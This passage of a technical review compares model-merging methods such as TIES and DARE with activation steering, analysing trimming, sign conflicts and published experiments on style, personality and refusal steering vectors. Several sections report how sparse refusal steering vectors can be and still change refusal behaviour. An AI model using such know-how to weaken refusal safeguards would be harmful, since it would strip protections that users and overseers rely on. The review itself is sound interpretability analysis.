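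The original coordinates had an average correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.25 for randomly rotated ones. The difference is small, but the original coordinates had the higher correlation in all twelve comparisons. de Varda and colleagues also compared the coordinates with brain scans of people reading the same sentences, and with linguistic properties such as grammatical correctness and how pleasant a word's meaning is. The original coordinates again did slightly better on average, by between 0.018 and 0.054 for the linguistic properties.

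When de Varda and colleagues instead searched for the rotation that gave the best match, it beat the original coordinates in every model and for every target, usually by a lot. A single rotation fitted to all sixteen linguistic tasks did about as well as rotations fitted to each property separately. The model's own axes are therefore slightly better than random ones and much worse than the best available.

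One of their results favours trimming. They fitted linear formulas to predict each linguistic property from the activations, and the weights in these formulas were concentrated on fewer coordinates in the original axes than in randomly rotated ones. They suggest that this kind of sparsity could limit interference but note that they didn't test it.

### How much of a steering vector does the model need?

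Two studies show directly that steering vectors for refusal still work after trimming. Neither tested other behaviours, so the exact percentages may not apply to them.

Cheng and colleagues tested several ways of removing entries from three kinds of refusal vector, one computed as a difference in means and two trained. The most successful methods estimated how strongly each entry influenced the model's next word and removed the least influential ones. With these methods, steering kept most of its effect after losing about 85% of the entries in Gemma 2 2B, 88% in Qwen3 8B and 96% in Llama 3.2 3B. Removing the smallest entries, as TIES does, worked up to about 80%, and removing entries at random worked up to about 40%.

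*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across four models, keeping only the largest 51% to 54% of a steering vector's entries preserved 97% to 101% of its effect. Siu and colleagues suggest that the small entries add noise, which would explain the values above 100%. With 512 test prompts, however, a difference of one percentage point could easily be chance.

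They take the sparsity as evidence of a privileged basis. But any vector with normally distributed entries can lose many of them without changing direction much, whatever the axes. The table gives the share of such a vector's squared length that remains, and the cosine similarity with the original:

| Entries kept | Squared length kept | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Largest 55% | 95% | 0.97 |
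| Largest 20% | 65% | 0.81 |
| Random 60% | 60% | 0.77 |
| Largest 10% | 44% | 0.66 |
| Random 10% | 10% | 0.32 |
| Largest 9 of 3,072 | 3% | 0.18 |

For each refusal vector, Siu and colleagues kept the fewest entries that accounted for 95% of its squared length. This took 51% to 54% of the entries, compared with 55% for a vector with normally distributed entries. This small difference is the only sign of special axes, and it probably comes from outliers, since the entries of each refusal vector looked roughly normal apart from one to eight extreme values.

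The two limits Cheng and colleagues found for simple removal also fit the table. Keeping the largest 20% of the entries or a random 60% leaves nearly the same cosine similarity to the original vector, so steering may simply tolerate a certain loss of direction and strength. If so, trimming would work about as well after a random rotation.

Siu and colleagues randomly rotated the steering vector and kept the same number of its largest entries, without rotating the model's activations. The steering effect fell to between 0.6% and 11.2% of normal. However, a randomly rotated vector is nearly perpendicular to the original, so we would expect it to fail even without trimming. A fairer test would rotate the vector, trim it and rotate it back before steering. For a vector with normally distributed entries, the result would have a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the original, and steering would probably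 still work.

The most extreme case in Cheng and colleagues' study is better evidence for special coordinates. In Llama 3.2 3B, they reduced the difference-in-means vector to 9 of its 3,072 entries, and its success rate on previously unused requests fell by only about 5%. If the vector's entries were normally distributed, any nine of them would hold at most about 3% of its squared length. Either these nine entries are unusually large or the model is unusually sensitive to those coordinates, and a random rotation would remove either advantage.

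The most important coordinates also overlapped between the three kinds of refusal vector, far more than expected by chance. But all three vectors steered the same behaviour at the same layer, so their effects depended on the sensitivities of the same later layers. We can't infer from this overlap whether vectors for different behaviours depend on the same coordinates.

An entry's size is also an imperfect guide to its importance, because RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a gain before the next layer uses it. A small entry with a large gain can matter more than a large entry with a small gain, so trimming after applying the gains might work better than trimming the raw vector. Both studies steered with one vector at a time, so they show that trimming does little harm to refusal steering, but not that it reduces interference between two behaviours.

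### Steering a few chosen dimensions

In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that steering every dimension of a block mixes helpful changes with harmful ones. They steered single dimensions of one attention head in Llama 2 7B and measured accuracy on yes-or-no questions. The unsteered model scored 70.5%, and the best method for steering the whole head raised this to 73.7%. Steering some single dimensions lowered the score, but steering one of them raised it to 74.5%. Steering four helpful dimensions together raised it further, and adding two harmful ones reduced the gain.

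The best single dimension was the highest-scoring of 32, so its score is probably somewhat inflated. Random directions through the same head would presumably also include helpful and harmful ones. The experiment didn't include random directions as a control, so the variation alone doesn't show that the axes are special.

The full method, AUSteer, compares the model's activations on correct and incorrect answers. It chooses at most 100 dimensions across all layers that are consistently higher for one than the other, and scales them up or down. The table gives average accuracy on five tests of common sense and arithmetic. The steering vector in the middle column is a difference in means added to every dimension of the residual stream.

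| Model | Unsteered | Steering vector | AUSteer on MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.0% | 58.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.2% | 81.1% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.6% | 80.6% | 81.5% |

AUSteer differs from a trimmed steering vector because the change it makes depends on the current activation. Feng and colleagues also tested a version on Gemma that added a constant to each chosen dimension. This version comes closest to a test of trimming, and it scored 82.1%, about one point higher than steering the whole stream. But the chosen dimensions could come from many layers, which may explain some of the advantage.

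The choice of dimensions mattered. With randomly chosen dimensions, AUSteer scored 79.1% on Gemma, less than a point above the unsteered model. Choosing the dimensions with the largest activation differences, which resembles trimming, gave 83.1%, close to the full method's 84.0%.

Different tasks shared very few of the chosen dimensions. Feng and colleagues interpret this as specialisation, though two random sets of 100 drawn from more than 100,000 dimensions would also rarely overlap. If the pattern holds for steering vectors in general, trimming them this heavily would leave almost no coordinates where two vectors could conflict, and so almost no conflicts for sign election to resolve.

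### Sign conflicts mostly restate an angle

The expected number of sign conflicts between two steering vectors follows from the angle between them. At any coordinate, a vector's entry is positive if the vector lies on one side of the plane perpendicular to that axis, and negative if it lies on the other. Two vectors conflict when the plane passes between them. For a randomly chosen axis, the probability of this is the angle divided by 180°. If $c$ is the cosine similarity, the expected conflict rate is

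$$\frac{\arccos(c)}{\pi}$$

This formula gives the rate of sign conflict, which is one minus the agreement rate from the earlier formula. It holds for any pair of vectors whose entries are roughly normally distributed. Unrelated vectors, with a cosine similarity near 0, conflict in sign at about half their coordinates, as nearly perpendicular task vectors do. Cosines of −0.45 and 0.46, which come from ORBIT, a steering method discussed later, give conflict rates of 65% and 35%.

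The conflict rate in a particular coordinate system can be quite different. The vectors (3, 1) and (−2, 2) conflict at one of their two coordinates, but after a rotation of 60° they conflict at both. Two perpendicular vectors have no conflicts if the axes run along them, because each vector then has only one non-zero entry, in a different coordinate from the other's. Sign election with the disjoint mean then returns their sum.

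Researchers can use the formula to check whether sign conflicts carry extra information. With 4,096 coordinates, the measured conflict rate for two random vectors should fall within about 1.6 percentage points of the prediction 95% of the time. A much larger difference would suggest that the axes matter in a way the angle doesn't capture. Without such a difference, counting conflicts is only a less precise way to measure cosine similarity.

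The next table extends the earlier calculation for two perpendicular vectors of equal length to other angles. The last two columns give the cosine similarity of the combined vector with each original, without trimming:

| Cosine between the vectors | Conflict rate | Plain sum | Sign election and disjoint mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.45 | 65% | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 0.46 | 35% | 0.85 | 0.79 |

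Sign election makes the combined vector less similar to both originals in every case, and the proportional loss is larger when there are more conflicts. The method could still help if the model treated single coordinates as separate controls, since similarity would then be the wrong measure. However, the original axes had only a small advantage in de Varda and colleagues' tests, which makes that unlikely.

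### Random dropping adds noise to the stream

DARE also works on single coordinates, although it doesn't care which are large or how their signs compare. With a drop probability of $p$, the rescaled vector $\hat v$ has the right component along the original $v$ on average, but it is much longer:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat v\cdot v] = \|v\|^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\|\hat v\|^2\big] = \frac{\|v\|^2}{1-p}$$

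The resulting vector's cosine similarity with the original is therefore about $\sqrt{1-p}$. At $p = 0.9$, this is 0.32, and the vector is 3.2 times as long as the original. About 90% of its squared length is noise.

DARE moves a task vector just as far from its original, but most of the errors cancel inside each layer, as the WizardMath experiment showed. A steering vector is added directly to the residual stream, so each coordinate there receives either ten times its intended change or none.

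Later layers can average out some of this noise, since they also add up many coordinates. Suppose a row of a later matrix has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with $v$ in a stream of 4,096 dimensions. After DARE at $p = 0.9$, the row responds as if the similarity were 0.3, give or take about 0.05, so it still detects the steering vector well. But rows unrelated to the behaviour are also disturbed by about 0.05, compared with 0.016 for the original vector.

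Normalisation adds to the damage. Suppose the activation has length 10 and a perpendicular steering vector has length 3. The original activation is then 0.96 times as long as the steered one, and the steering vector is 0.29 times as long. With DARE, the added vector has a length of about 9.5. The noise makes the steered activation longer, so the ratios for the original activation and the original steering vector fall to 0.73 and 0.22.

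Cheng and colleagues' limit of about 40% for randomly removing entries also suggests that steering vectors tolerate less dropping than task vectors. Their experiment isn't a direct test of DARE, because they don't mention rescaling the remaining entries. Without rescaling, removing 90% of the entries would leave only a tenth of the intended strength, which could explain a failure by itself.

### Could better coordinates help?

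The stream's own axes are far from the best available, so one option is to learn new ones before trimming or comparing vectors. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*. They paired each activation from text containing a behaviour or topic with the most similar activation from text without it, and took the difference. This gave thousands of small steering vectors, instead of the single vector that the usual difference in means gives.

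They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each vector from a few learned directions. It had 16 directions, used about four at a time, and could only add them. An automated filter kept between two and seven directions that were distinct and relevant. For example, the autoencoder split a steering vector for medical text into directions for cell signalling, treatments, research findings and diseases.

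Hiramatsu and colleagues tested how consistent each direction was by steering the model on 128 general instructions and having another language model name the main concept that steering introduced. They measured how similar the names were across instructions. For medical text, the average similarity was 0.14 to 0.21 with the ordinary steering vector and 0.33 to 0.46 with the learned directions. For unsafe text, the learned directions were also more consistent in three of four settings. They found that the filter explains part of the improvement, but in most settings the learned directions still beat randomly chosen small steering vectors that passed the same filter.

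Using the SVD in place of the autoencoder recovered some of the same medical topics, but in some settings it also produced directions for climate change, environmental damage and neural networks.

Trimming is easier to interpret in learned coordinates like these, because removing an entry removes a concept that people can name and test. Sign election has no role, since no coefficient is negative. Two behaviours can still work against each other, because the learned directions may not be perpendicular and can partly cancel when added. We could detect this by measuring the angles between the directions, but not by voting on signs at each coordinate.

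Applying the KnOTS approach to steering vectors, by taking an SVD of the vectors themselves, wouldn't make sign election work either. For two steering vectors of equal length, the SVD gives one axis along their sum and one along their difference. Both vectors have the same entry on the first axis and exactly opposite entries on the second, so the vote on the second axis is a tie. KnOTS has more numbers to compare in weight space, because each task contributes a whole row of them for every shared direction, while a steering vector contributes only one.

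## What happens when merging and steering are tested side by side?

In the two studies that compare merging and steering most directly, merged weights controlled several behaviours at once much better than summed steering vectors did. But neither study shows that the steering vectors worked well alone, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from interference. No one seems to have published an experiment that trims several steering vectors, elects signs and adds the result to a model's activations. The closest experiment applies TIES to vectors that rescale activations.

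### Three writing styles in every combination

Kunda and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for three writing styles on each of three models (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Mistral-7B and Gemma 4 E2B). One adapter made the model explain everything through a laboured analogy, one made it answer in bullet points, and one made it use pompous, archaic language. A single answer can show all three styles, so the task allows a perfect score. GPT-5.5 wrote about 10,000 training answers for each style, and a separate classifier for each style judged the outputs.

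They tested each combination with 100 answers. A style's score is the share of answers that show it, averaged over the four combinations that include it: the style alone, two pairs, and all three together. The table shows the average score across the three styles. "First-order" vectors are the ones Kunda and colleagues derived from adapters, using the approximation described earlier.

| Method | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
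|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged adapters, plain sum | 89.4% | 76.7% | 68.5% | 78.2% |
| First-order vectors, all layers | 76.4% | 32.6% | 33.7% | 47.6% |
| First-order vectors, one layer | 55.4% | 40.7% | 31.8% | 42.6% |
| Difference in means, one layer | 24.5% | 31.6% | 26.2% | 27.4% |

The merged adapters acted in every layer, while the main steering tests changed only one. Steering in all layers closed about three-fifths of the gap in Qwen. In Mistral it made the score worse, because analogies almost disappeared (from 17.1% of answers with one layer to 0.3% with all). In Gemma it made little difference. The number of layers therefore explains much of the gap in only one of the three models.

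Kunda and colleagues also measured how evenly the first-order vectors' squared length was spread over the layers. It was concentrated in the equivalent of about 7 layers in Qwen, 11 in Mistral and 20 in Gemma. Fixed vectors came closest to the merged adapters in Qwen, where the squared length was concentrated in the fewest layers, though with three models this could be a coincidence.

### Weak vectors or interference?

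Because the scores include single styles, a method that worked perfectly with one style and failed with every combination would still score 25%. The 27.4% average for difference-in-means vectors could therefore come from weak vectors or from good vectors that interfere.

The scores for individual styles are more informative. With difference-in-means vectors, only 2.1% of answers used analogies. Even if all of those answers came from steering with the analogy vector alone, that vector would have succeeded only 8.4% of the time by itself, so it mostly failed even without interference from other vectors.

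Excessive strength may be the reason. In the sample outputs for the analogy style, Gemma mostly repeated the word "imagine", and Mistral produced a similar loop. Kunda and colleagues took each method's settings from the paper that introduced it and did not tune them for these models. Their classifiers also check only for style, so the scores don't measure coherence.

The first-order vectors' advantage over other steering methods is also uneven, and most of the average gain comes from Qwen. In Qwen, the vectors scored 55.4%, compared with 25.4% for the best alternative, Linear-AcT, which rescales and shifts each activation coordinate. Their lead over the best alternative was 1.5 points in Mistral and 0.5 points in Gemma.

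### HeRD-Merging adds a correction for each combination

Kunda and colleagues' own merging method, HeRD-Merging, improved the first-order vectors further. It adds a trained correction to the plain sum for every combination of two or more behaviours:

$$\Delta W(s) = \sum_k s_k\,\Delta W_k + \sum_{|S|\geq 2} \eta_S\Big(\prod_{t\in S}s_t\Big)R_S$$

Here $\Delta W_k$ is the weight change for behaviour $k$, $S$ is a combination of behaviours, $R_S$ is a low-rank matrix and $\eta_S$ is a number from 0 to 1. The product is zero unless every behaviour in $S$ is switched on, so the correction for analogies with bullet points has no effect when only analogies are switched on.

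The training has two stages:

1. **Train the corrections.** With every $\eta_S$ set to 1, adjust the matrices $R_S$ so that the merged model's next-word probabilities match a target. The target starts from the base model's log-probabilities and adds the change that each adapter makes by itself.
2. **Choose their strengths.** Keep the matrices fixed and choose the $\eta_S$ to balance four goals: matching the target, keeping the response to the coefficients close to a straight line, keeping it similar across prompts, and keeping the corrections small.

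The second and third goals make the merged model easier to copy with fixed vectors. But the earlier expansion in the coefficients misses such corrections, so Kunda and colleagues use a first-order approximation in the weight change $\Delta W(s)$ instead. Each combination of behaviours then gets its own extra steering vector, which they add only when all the behaviours in that combination are active.

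With one layer, this raised the average from 42.6% to 46.4%, with gains of 9.3 points in Qwen, 1.8 in Mistral and 0.2 in Gemma. For a single behaviour the corrections are zero and the two methods use the same vector, so the whole gain should come from combinations of behaviours. Combinations make up three-quarters of each score, so the gain on them should be about 5 points on average and 12 in Qwen.

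This is fairly good evidence that a correction for combinations can help steering, at least in Qwen. But someone has to train a correction for every combination, which means four for three behaviours and would mean 1,013 for ten. That loses much of the convenience of storing one vector per behaviour. The corrections also helped steering more than merging, where HeRD-Merging scored 79.9%, compared with 78.2% for the plain sum.

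### Why TIES did badly on the same adapters

The plain sum easily beat TIES on these adapters, but most of that difference may come from the strength of the merged vector. As a rough check, "strength kept" below is the merged vector's component along a task vector, divided by that task vector's length, for a three-way merge. The calculation assumes a coefficient of 1 and perpendicular task vectors of equal length with normally distributed entries.

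| Merge | Style score | Calculated strength kept |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 78.2% | 100% |
| Sum with DARE | 78.5% | 100% |
| TIES with DARE | 77.8% | 93% |
| TIES | 60.9% | 54% |

TIES weakens even a single style, because keeping only the largest 20% of a vector's entries leaves about 65% of its strength. Sign election and the disjoint mean then remove more strength when other styles are present. KnOTS didn't solve the problem, as TIES with KnOTS scored 64.6%.

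Dropping entries with DARE first removes almost all of the loss. With three vectors and a drop rate of 90%, only about one in ten of the remaining non-zero coordinates has values from more than one vector. Sign election therefore changes few coordinates, and the result is close to the plain sum with added noise.

Kunda and colleagues ran TIES with its default settings and report no search for a better coefficient, so their result is stronger evidence against those defaults than against trimming or sign election in general. The pattern also varies between models. In Gemma, TIES with DARE had the best average, 71.9%, and TIES alone scored 56.8% on pompous language versus 50.0% for the plain sum, though the confidence intervals overlap.

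### Behaviours that a program can check

*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski et al., 2026) compared merged adapters with summed steering vectors on stricter tasks. It used fifteen requirements for an answer's language, length, letter case or number of sentences, such as "answer in French" or "use 10 to 50 words". Each combination of requirements was tested on 1,000 prompts in Qwen3-8B, and a program counted an answer as correct only if it met every requirement in the combination.

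Each requirement had its own LoRA adapter, trained to imitate the same model when it had the instruction in its prompt. The adapters were merged with DARE followed by a weighted average. For steering, difference-in-means vectors were each multiplied by 3, and their sum was added at layer 10. The multiplier was chosen using single behaviours.

Their own method instead learns an artificial word, or "steering token", for each requirement and places it after the prompt. It also learns a linking token that acts roughly like "and". They trained the linking token on pairs drawn from eleven of the requirements and held out the other four, including German and title case.

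| Method | Pairs | Pairs with held-out requirements | Triples | Triples with held-out requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed steering vectors | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Merged adapters | 81.5% | 44.8% | 58.4% | 17.6% |
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Steering tokens, no linking token | 81.3% | 62.1% | 59.6% | 33.2% |
| Steering tokens with linking token | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% |

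Radevski and colleagues' steering vectors failed almost completely, with a judge model rating the quality of the steered answers at 1.1 out of 5 on average. This looks more like a broken model than ordinary interference. When Subbiah and colleagues combined two vectors that they had tuned separately, scores fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100. Radevski and colleagues don't report how well each of their vectors worked alone, so the experiment can't show whether interference or poor vectors caused the failure. If the vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the sum of two is 41% longer than either one, which may have pushed the activations too far.

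The requirements also suit adapters better than steering vectors. Stopping after exactly three sentences depends on what the model has already written, but a constant vector doesn't change as the answer grows. Each adapter was also trained on tens of thousands of examples, while a difference in means requires no training. The study therefore compares trained weight changes with untrained activation changes, as do Kunda and colleagues when they use difference-in-means vectors as a baseline.

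Radevski and colleagues interpret the merged adapters' drop from 81.5% to 44.8% as a failure to generalise to new combinations. But nobody trained the adapters on any combination, so every pair was equally new. Some held-out requirements are harder to combine. German, for example, capitalises all nouns, which conflicts with the rules for title case. Written instructions also did worse on these pairs, though by less.

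Three merged adapters seem to interfere with one another. If failures were independent, the 81.5% score on pairs would imply about 90% for each requirement and 74% for triples, but the measured score on triples was 58.4%. Averaging three adapters instead of two also weakens each one, so dilution may account for some of the loss.

Behaviours can interfere even when their vectors are never added together. Each steering token has its own position in the prompt, so two tokens' entries can't cancel. On the requirements that were not held out, single tokens succeeded 94.7% of the time, which would give about 90% for pairs if failures were independent. Without the linking token, pairs reached only 81.3%, and reversing the order of two tokens changed accuracy by 25 points on average. The linking token removed nearly all of this loss, which a fix for colliding entries could not have done because no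 entries collided.

### Personality traits in weights and in activations

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, tested DARE and TIES on behaviours much like those people steer. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on dialogues showing a high or low level of each Big Five trait: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They then merged five task vectors at a time, one for each trait. They used 32 combinations of high and low traits and four coefficients from 0.1 to 0.4, producing 128 merged models.

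The merged models answered a personality questionnaire in an interview style, and GPT-4o scored the answers. The table gives the correlation between each trait's intended level and its measured level, averaged over the five traits. A value of 1 would mean perfect control. NPTI changes the activations of individual neurons linked to each trait.

| Method | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.58 | 0.55 |
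| Sum with DARE | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| TIES | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| NPTI | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Written prompt | 0.83 | 0.88 |

With one task vector at a time, the correlation was above 0.9 in Llama, so combining the traits clearly reduced control. TIES alone did not help in Llama and made control much worse in Qwen. NPTI had the lowest score in Llama and nearly the lowest in Qwen, but it was already weak with single traits. In Llama, NPTI moved agreeableness only between 3.0 and 4.2 on a five-point scale, while scaling a task vector moved agreeableness between 1.1 and 4.9. NPTI's low score is therefore poor evidence that activation changes interfere more than weight changes.

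All the task vectors had cosine similarities above 0.3 with one another, including the high and low versions of the same trait, so they probably share a good deal of general conversational style. Subtraction gives further evidence of this, because subtracting either the high or the low vector lowered the score below the base model's for all five traits. Openness, for example, fell from 4.24 to 2.28 when Sun and colleagues subtracted the high-openness vector, and to 3.44 when they subtracted the low-openness vector. They nevertheless conclude that subtracting a low-trait vector raises the trait.

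Sun and colleagues suggest that DARE helps by reducing this overlap. That explanation is doubtful, because random dropping keeps the shared part on average. If the two masks are independent, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\tau_1\cdot\hat\tau_2] = \tau_1\cdot\tau_2$$

Dropping half the entries, as in this study, reduces a cosine similarity of 0.3 to about 0.15, but only because the noise makes each vector longer. The part the vectors share is as large as before.

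Increased strength is a better explanation for why DARE helped TIES. At this drop rate, DARE doubles the remaining entries, and the disjoint mean doesn't undo the doubling because it ignores the zeros. Each trait therefore has more effect in the merged model. Strength can't explain why DARE also helped the plain sum, because DARE leaves the sum's expected strength unchanged. That gain appeared in both models, which makes it harder to dismiss than a single result, but its cause is unclear.

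The nearest counterpart in activation space is *BILLY*, in which Pai, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged difference-in-means vectors for personas such as an environmentalist and a creative professional. They added the average at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2 and had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers to creativity tests from 1 to 5. In Llama 3.1 8B, originality on a test of unusual uses for everyday objects rose from 3.73 to 4.38. Prompting the model to take several roles gave 4.05.

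When Pai and colleagues merged persona vectors, creativity ratings rose with up to three vectors and then stayed about the same up to seven. This is compatible with the losses in the other studies, because the ratings measure how creative an answer is, and an answer can be creative even if it has lost most of one persona, such as the environmentalist. Every mixture that included the creative professional was rated very creative, so that one vector may account for much of the effect.

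They also measured how far steering moved the activations along each persona's own vector. The mixture of two personas moved the activations in both directions, but less far towards the creative professional than the creative professional's vector did alone. Averaging dilutes each vector, which would produce this result even without interference. The study didn't include merged weights or a merging fix, so its results can't be compared directly with those for personality task vectors.

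### The nearest test of TIES on activations

None of these experiments applies TIES to steering vectors. Kunda and colleagues used it only on adapters, and Sun and colleagues only on task vectors. In its survey of earlier work, *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) lists three usual ways to combine steering vectors, and sign election is not among them. The vectors are made perpendicular, made both perpendicular and sparse, or just added if they are already nearly perpendicular.

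A direct test would need only a few stored vectors and no training. It should compare TIES with a plain sum of the same length, for the reasons given above. It should also include the random-rotation control suggested earlier for trimming, to check whether the residual stream's own coordinates matter.

The closest existing evidence is the (IA)³ experiment by Yadav and colleagues. (IA)³ trains a vector $l$ that multiplies the activations coordinate by coordinate. If we write $l = 1 + \delta$, the change is

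$$h' = l \odot h = h + \delta \odot h$$

The task vector is $\delta$, so TIES here trims numbers that act directly on activations and elects their signs. TIES closed a third of the gap between the plain sum and the separate models, more than the 7% to 23% it closed with fully fine-tuned models.

Most of this gain seems to come from restoring the size of the merged entries. Yadav and colleagues compared entries that were large for only one task with entries that were large for several. Plain averaging shrank the first group far more, and trimming and then taking a mean that ignores zeros made the two groups about equal. In the earlier ablation, sign election and trimming themselves added little. Using the joint model's signs helped much more, but a person combining stored steering vectors would not have them.

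Rescaling also differs from steering in what it does to an input. If $\delta$ is 0.5 at some coordinate, an activation of 2 becomes 3, an activation of −2 becomes −3, and an activation of 0 stays at 0. Adding a steering vector with the entry 0.5 would raise all three by 0.5. The (IA)³ change can therefore leave an input alone when its activations are zero at the rescaled coordinates, as a weight change can. In fact it is a weight change, because the next linear layer computes

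$$W(l\odot h) = \big(W\,\text{diag}(l)\big)\,h$$

which is the same as multiplying each column of $W$ by one entry of $l$.

The coordinates differ too. (IA)³ normally rescales the keys and values in attention and the hidden units of each MLP, rather than the residual stream. Unlike the stream, the hidden units clearly have a privileged basis. Rescaling also depends on the axes by definition. Suppose $l$ is (1.5, 1), which stretches the first coordinate and leaves the second alone. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same operation becomes

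$$\begin{pmatrix}1.25 & 0.25\\ 0.25 & 1.25\end{pmatrix}$$

up to the signs of the off-diagonal entries. This mixes the two coordinates, so no vector of separate multipliers could produce it. Training with (IA)³ thus has to express each task through the model's own coordinates, which gives trimming and sign election meaningful units to work on. A difference in means has no such constraint, and a success for TIES with (IA)³ is only weak evidence that it would help with steering vectors in the residual stream.

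## Which merging fixes have counterparts in steering?

Several merging fixes other than TIES do have counterparts in steering. The table pairs them by the fault they address.

| Fault | Fix in merging | Fix in steering |
|---|---|---|
| One vector is much longer than another | Scaling coefficients | Rotating the activation instead of adding to it |
| Vectors overlap in direction | Making singular vectors perpendicular | Setting a coordinate for each steering vector |
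| A vector acts on the wrong inputs | Training for weight disentanglement | Gates that vary each vector's strength |
| Earlier changes shift the inputs to later layers | Correcting the merged model's activations | Fitting each vector with the earlier ones active |

The evidence is best for gates, and they work by making a steering vector behave more like a weight change.

### Unequal lengths

If one vector is much longer than another, their sum points mostly in the longer one's direction. For example, when two perpendicular vectors differ in length by a factor of 2.8, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the longer one and 0.34 with the shorter.

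In merging, a separate scaling coefficient for each task can correct this, but the benefit seems small. *Representation Surgery for Multi-Task Model Merging* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compares three versions of task arithmetic on the eight image tasks with ViT-B/32. Accuracy was 69.1% with one coefficient for all tasks and layers, 71.1% with a learned coefficient for each task, and 80.1% with a learned coefficient for each task in each layer.

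The relative lengths of steering vectors also change from layer to layer. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured difference-in-means vectors for personality traits, such as empathy and deception, in Llama 3.2 3B. The longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 but only 1.4 times at layer 14, and different traits had the longest vector at different layers. The paper also measured vectors for tones of voice at layer 14. "Concise" and "expert" partly opposed each other (cosine similarity −0.45), while "casual" and "empathetic" overlapped (0.46).

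Their method, ORBIT, rotates activations towards the desired behaviours. It first uses the SVD to build one subspace that contains all the steering vectors, plus one extra direction for each behaviour. Then, for each new token, it does the following:

1. Measure the activation's component along each steering vector, scaled to length 1. If the component is negative, open a gate $g_k$ equal to its size. Otherwise set $g_k$ to zero.
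2. Add up the unit vectors, weighted by their gates, and scale the total to length 1. This gives the target direction $t$.
3. Turn the part of the activation inside the subspace, $h_{\text{in}}$, to point along $t$ without changing its length. Leave the rest, $h_\perp$, alone:

$$h' = \|h_{\text{in}}\|\,t + h_\perp$$

The steering vectors' original lengths don't affect this rotation, but it can be too drastic. Suppose an activation has components of −0.1 and 3 along two perpendicular steering vectors. Only the first gate opens, so ORBIT corrects the tiny shortfall in the first behaviour by changing the components to 3 and 0, which erases the second behaviour.

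ORBIT can also add a "boost" after the rotation. The boost is defined as the original difference-in-means vector multiplied by the gate, so it is ordinary steering with a variable coefficient. On pairs of traits in Qwen2.5-7B, the unsteered model scored about 1.7 out of 10, rotation alone scored 2.43, and rotation with the standard boost scored 3.51, so the boost supplied more than half of the gain.

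The next table gives the rise in score over the unsteered model, averaged across three models. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer showed the target behaviours.

| Behaviours steered | Added vectors | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trait | 1.22 | 2.09 |
| 2 traits | 0.45 | 1.91 |
| 3 traits | 0.27 | 1.73 |
| 1 tone | 2.22 | 2.51 |
| 2 tones | 0.76 | 1.12 |
| 3 tones | 0.42 | 0.48 |

ORBIT lost little when it combined traits but more than half its effect when it combined tones. The trait vectors differed more in length than the tone vectors and mostly pointed in separate directions, so ORBIT may handle unequal lengths better than overlapping directions. The comparison isn't a clean test of this, because ORBIT acted in every layer while the added vectors acted in one. Some tones may also be hard to combine by any method.

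A later comparison removes both of ORBIT's advantages. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, scaled all steering vectors to length 1 and added them in every layer, with a tuned coefficient for each behaviour. They combined a target language with a second behaviour, such as humour or formality, in nine models. Plain addition scored 49.6 out of 100 and ORBIT 48.2. ORBIT was better for three of the nine target languages and worse for six. The behaviours differ from the original ones, but the result suggests that well-scaled addition can do about as well as rotation.

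### Overlapping directions

TSV-Merge reduces overlap between tasks by making their input directions perpendicular to each other and doing the same for their output directions. Only the change to the output directions can have a counterpart in steering, because a steering vector has no input direction.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, describe each activation by how much of each steering vector it contains:

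$$x = r + \sum_j z_j u_j$$

Here $u_j$ is a steering vector of length 1, $z_j$ is its coordinate, and $r$ is perpendicular to all the steering vectors. The method orthogonalises the behaviours in the sense that one can change any $z_j$ without changing the others. However, it does not change the steering vectors. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ have a cosine similarity of 0.6, raising $z_2$ by 1 still moves the activation by 0.6 along $u_1$. TSV-Merge, by contrast, replaces the directions with perpendicular ones.

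Adding $\alpha$ to a coordinate and converting back gives $x + \alpha u_j$, which is plain steering. Ogasawara and colleagues nevertheless report that an additive version of their method helped when they steered against sycophancy and towards warmth. Its warmth score was 42%, compared with 30% for plain addition. Because the two operations are the same, the difference must come from something else, such as the size of the steps.

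The coordinates become useful when we set them to a chosen value instead of adding to them. An activation that already shows a trait then moves less than one that doesn't. Ogasawara and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 7B Chat with multiple-choice questions about traits such as seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems. They scored each trait by how much the model preferred answers showing it. The table gives averages for five pairs of steering vectors with cosine similarities of 0.62 to 0.87. Range is how far steering could move one trait's score, so higher is better. Sensitivity is how much that score varied with the strength of the other trait, so lower is better.

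| Method | Range, other trait at −1 | Range, other trait at +1 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add both vectors | 1.55 | 1.79 | 1.51 |
| Set one trait, then the other | 3.22 | 3.04 | 0.98 for the trait set first, 0.36 for the second |
| Set both coordinates together | 3.22 | 3.51 | 0.83 |

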